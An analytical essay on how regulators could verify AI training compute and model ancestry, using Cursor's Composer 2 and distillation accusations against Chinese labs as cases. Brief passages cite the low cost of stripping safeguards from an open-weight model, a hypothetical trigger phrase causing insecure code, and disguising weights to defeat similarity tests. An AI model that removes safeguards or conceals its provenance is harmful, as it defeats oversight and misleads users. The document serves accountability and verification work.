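Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers must keep technical documentation on a model's architecture, training process, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model has systemic risk. Whether they are exempt can therefore depend on the model's total training compute, which the documentation would help to verify.

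To settle whether a model was newly pretrained, an inspector would need the weights from the start of the run. These would be random numbers only if the run was fresh. Copies saved later would show whether the finished model came from that run. The inspector could also repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of training from one saved copy and check that the result closely matches the next saved copy.

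To establish the compute total, the inspector would need both token counts and logs of chip use, which give separate estimates. A gap between the estimates much larger than the one for Olmo 3 would suggest that some training is missing from the records or that the records are faulty. The inspector would also need separate logs for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, because the pretraining token count includes neither.

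A developer could falsify some of these records, but outside tests can help check them. If the developer submits the order of its training data, the inspector can use Kuditipudi and colleagues' test to see whether the finished model carries a trace of that order. A match would support the records, though it wouldn't rule out training that the developer left out of them.

California and New York don't require developers to include a compute figure in their transparency reports. New York's new oversight office could ask for one, because the amended law lets it decide what information large developers must file. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider how easily outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition.

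Even complete records of a declared run can't show that there was no other run. To rule one out, an inspector would have to account for all of a company's computing capacity, using data-centre logs, cloud bills and electricity records. Suppose a company's chips could realistically have performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and its declared training, experiments and service to users used 4 × 10²⁶. The remaining 10²⁶ might be idle time, or it might have gone into training an undeclared model at the American threshold.

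## Who answers for a derivative model

An inspector who wants a model's training records has to know which companies hold them. If one company built its model from another's, each holds part of the records, and the later company may not have disclosed the earlier model. The earlier model's identity also determines whose licence applies, which known flaws users should check for, and how the two companies divide their legal duties.

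### Licence terms that follow the weights

Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License lets other companies modify the model and distribute the result. They must display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. The naming clause also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so it can apply to a distilled model that contains none of Meta's weights.

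Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a company to display "Kimi K2" prominently in a commercial product's interface only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Willison (2026) quotes the clause, which also covers derivative works. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a stricter licence, which requires a business that sells access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months.

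Proof of ancestry doesn't settle what these clauses mean. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked what counts as a derivative work of Kimi K2, and whether the clause applies to a company that only uses Kimi to clean a dataset and then trains its own model on that data. The two models would share no weights, so a weight test would correctly find no link, but a court might still decide that the company owed Moonshot credit.

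### Flaws, safeguards and duties

In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen want American businesses to rely less on Chinese models, but undisclosed origin causes the same problem whatever country the model comes from. Suppose researchers discover that a phrase makes an open-weight model write insecure code. People using a model derived from it can test for the same flaw, but they may never realize they should if they don't know where their model came from. Further training may have removed the flaw, so a model's origin alone doesn't show that the flaw is still there.

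Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than pretraining it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40 percent of that speed. Then $3,000 buys about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the pretraining compute of Zhipu's earlier GLM-5. Under the European Union's one-third rule, someone who used that much compute to modify the model would not become the provider of a new one. But the rule is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that removing the safeguards had changed the model's risks enough to make that person a provider.

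If a modifier becomes a provider, the Commission's guidelines require it to document only its modification, including the training it did and the data it used. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the rest. The modifier of a model with systemic risk has much fuller duties, because it must also assess and reduce the risks of the resulting model. That is hard to do well without detailed knowledge of the parent model's training, which the original developer may not have published.

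### How Composer 2's parent became public

Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, was vague about the origin of its models from the start. When it released the first Composer model in 2025, a user asked whether it had fine-tuned an existing open model. As Willison recounts, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush answered only that "our primary focus is on RL [reinforcement learning] post-training".

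Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, again without naming the parent model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg the company had trained the model exclusively on code. That could only have been true of Cursor's own training, because Composer 2's base was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained on general text and images.

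According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found the link within hours by sending Cursor's requests through a proxy server, a program that relays and records network traffic. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. The Decoder instead attributes the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model themselves. Some of them publicly objected to the missing credit and later deleted their posts.

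Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". The internal name was evidence that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, but not proof, since a developer can give a model any internal name. It also didn't show how much training Cursor had added. Cursor confirmed the base model within hours. Sanger said it had been "a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement and promised to name the base model next time.

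Later that month, *Composer 2 Technical Report* named Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explained the choice. Cursor had compared candidates on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state, and how well they predicted the company's own code.

If the internal name had stayed hidden, outsiders would have had much weaker evidence. Cursor didn't release Composer 2's weights, so outsiders couldn't have compared them with Kimi's. They could have used an output test such as Stemma, but long additional training can make such tests fail, and Cursor says it trained the model a great deal.

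### Whether Cursor broke the licence

A user in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* on Cursor's forum quoted Kimi K2.5's licence and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. The clause is the same as Kimi K2's, except that the product must display "Kimi K2.5". Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder. An average of $400 a month from each business customer would have exceeded the revenue threshold, so the clause could plausibly have applied.

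Moonshot congratulated Cursor and did not accuse it of a breach. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". The statement doesn't explain whether that agreement replaced the duty to display Kimi's name. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first. Both companies agree on which base model Cursor used, but without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether Cursor met its obligations.

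### What share of the compute was Cursor's

VentureBeat reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports the same split as a share of pretraining, which would be a very different claim.

Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training, including the earlier training of Kimi K2. If this total is the quarter Robinson referred to, Cursor added about three times as much, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using that much on continued pretraining alone would have taken about 90 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Zhipu used for GLM-5. VentureBeat's version is more plausible, because reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate many attempts at each task.

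On these figures, Cursor added three times the original compute, nine times the amount that normally makes a modifier a provider in the EU. But this overstates Cursor's share, because Kimi K2.5's total is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that threshold, the one-third test counts only compute that directly updates the weights and leaves out the generated attempts. Cursor would still reach one third if only a ninth of its compute went into updating weights.

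The full total, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Even if Robinson counted only the 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot added to Kimi K2, the total would still be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor might reply that a model specialized in code isn't general-purpose. Sanger said Composer 2 wouldn't help with taxes or be able to write poems, although its parent was trained for much more than coding.

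The compute split comes from Cursor, which had just been criticized for passing off another company's work as its own and had a reason to emphasize its contribution. Outsiders couldn't check the split even if they had Composer 2's weights. They could confirm that the model descends from Kimi K2.5, but they couldn't measure how much compute Cursor had added.

Cursor was more open about the next version, Composer 2.5, and said in its announcement that the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (Cursor). Handyai's *Model Drop* reports that 85 percent of the compute was now Cursor's. By the same method as before, Cursor's share would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

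The Chinese origin remained a political problem. The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 and sent a letter to Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that by November, Anysphere had told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor was already training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

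### Accusations of distillation

Cursor could confirm Composer 2's origin by naming the weights it started from. Accusations of distillation are harder to resolve because the student's developer takes only the teacher's outputs, so a weight test has nothing to detect.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said it had identified the companies partly from IP addresses and metadata, the technical details attached to each request.

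If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion that Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. A company could therefore pretrain a model from scratch and also distil Claude on this scale. The distilled text could still have mattered, because a modest number of good worked examples can greatly improve a model in post-training.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying "we have information" that this happened, and reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of accessing American models and avoid detection. Kratsios objected to covert, large-scale distillation,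 but called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

Outsiders could not examine K3's weights when Kratsios made the accusation, because Moonshot released them several days later. The weights wouldn't have settled the matter anyway, because Fable's weights are not public and outsiders have nothing to compare K3's with. Even if they could compare the two, a match would be evidence of copied weights, which Kratsios had not alleged.

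In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These statements concern whether distillation is wrong and how much it helped, but they don't address the allegation that particular companies used fraudulent accounts.

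### Account logs and the released model

A provider's logs can show that a group of accounts sent similar requests, shared payment details or kept changing addresses after being blocked. They can also contain the exact text the accounts received. Only the provider has these logs, and it has commercial reasons to accuse a rival. It may be unable to publish them without exposing customers or teaching others how to avoid detection.

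Even complete logs end when the text leaves the provider's servers, so they can't show that the recipient trained a model on it, or which model. A company might have collected the answers to evaluate a competitor, or discarded them because they were of little use.

The released model's output is a different kind of evidence. The model may repeat phrases common in the teacher's output or identify itself as the teacher, but it could also have learned to do so from web pages written by chatbots.

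A provider could connect the two kinds of evidence with an experiment. For each request from a suspicious account, it would generate two answers, send one chosen at random and keep the other private. Once the suspected student was released, the provider would check which answer the student assigned a higher probability. If the student hadn't trained on the sent answers, they should score higher about half the time. If they scored higher for 560 of 1,000 requests, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

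This test relies on the provider's random choice, much as Kuditipudi and colleagues' test relies on the random order of training data. Similar writing styles can't produce a false match, because both answers come from the same teacher. The answers could still have reached the student indirectly, for example if the account's owner had posted them online. The provider would also need a record of its random choices that others could verify, and either the student's weights or an API that returns probabilities for submitted text.

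### How much proof is enough

Thakur and Khoury, who developed the centered residual signature for comparing weights, caution that it gives "a similarity score, not a legal determination". A high score doesn't by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing, and they recommend combining it with metadata, release records and human review. Like most similarity scores, theirs can't show which company copied from the other.

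What else an accuser needs depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What has to be shown | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a regulator | A reasonable suspicion | Output comparison, tokenizer match or leaked model name |
| Public accusation of copied weights | Probable descent, after checking other explanations | Weight test with independent models and a known descendant as controls |
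| Licence claim | Descent, a clause that applies, and a breach | Weight test, together with contracts and figures for users or revenue |
| Accusation of distillation | Collection of outputs and their use in training | Account logs, together with training records or a test of the student |

US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A good weight test can easily show shared weights to that standard, but output tests may not meet it. Suppose an accuser has a 1 in 20 chance of being right before running Stemma, which found about 88 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A positive result raises the probability of descent to 82 percent. If the false positive rate for similar independent models is 6 percent, as it could be for models from one company, the probability is only 44 percent, which is too low for the claim to succeed.

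A licence holder has to prove more than where a model's weights came from. If Moonshot had sued Cursor, even with a perfect weight test the court would still have had to decide whether Cursor earned enough for the clause to apply and whether the agreement through Fireworks had changed Cursor's duties. For a closed model, the licence holder would first need a court order to access the weights.

A public accuser can't force a company to produce records, and a mistaken accusation can damage the company before it has time to respond, as the Solar Open dispute showed. The accuser should therefore ask the company for an explanation first and publish the comparison with its controls, so that others can check it. A leaked name like Composer 2's is enough to justify a pointed question, but not a claim that the company has broken a licence.

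A low similarity score doesn't always clear a company accused of copying, because the company may have disguised the weights. Thakur and Khoury simulated this by shuffling the hidden units in fine-tuned models from four families. Ordinary cosine similarity lost over 93 percent of its signal, while their own score stayed the same. But a company could defeat that score too. In small networks that weren't language models, they lowered it to the cut-off for independent models with only a 1.5 percent loss of performance. Getting it reliably below the cut-off reduced performance by 12 percent.

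### Declared lineage

Developers could avoid many of these disputes by stating where their models come from, and some already do. The listing for a compressed copy of Kimi K2.5 on aiappdex has a machine-readable tag that names Moonshot's model as its parent and gives the relationship as "quantized". If someone discovers a flaw in a model, software could follow such tags from one model to the next to find all its declared descendants.

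The records are often incomplete, even when the information is public. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base model of Kimi K2.5 as "undefined", although Moonshot has explained that the model started from Kimi K2.

The US government is considering a limited form of compulsory disclosure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to Airbnb, for example, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support. It is also unclear whether a business would have to disclose that it uses Composer 2, an American product built on Chinese weights. A rule that covers only the model a company uses directly would miss such cases.

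A more useful record would list the exact parent version, the kind of training added, the token counts and compute, and the company that did each part. It would give regulators the figures they need to apply the one-third rule. It could also include the licence terms and any separate agreement, which remained unclear in Cursor's case.

Such a record is only as reliable as the company that writes it. Thakur and Khoury point out that the usual technical safeguards have gaps. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify the exact parent, but it changes completely if even one weight does, so it can't link the parent to a fine-tune. Developers can also hide a watermark in a model's weights or behaviour, but they have to do so before release, and an earlier survey of watermarks for image-recognition models found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

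Weight tests can check a declared parent, but they are less useful for finding an undeclared one. The inspector has to guess which models to compare, and can't include one that its developer never released. For a closed model like Composer 2, the inspector also needs legal power to see the weights. Without that power, a disclosure rule would depend largely on honesty, leaks and whistleblowers.
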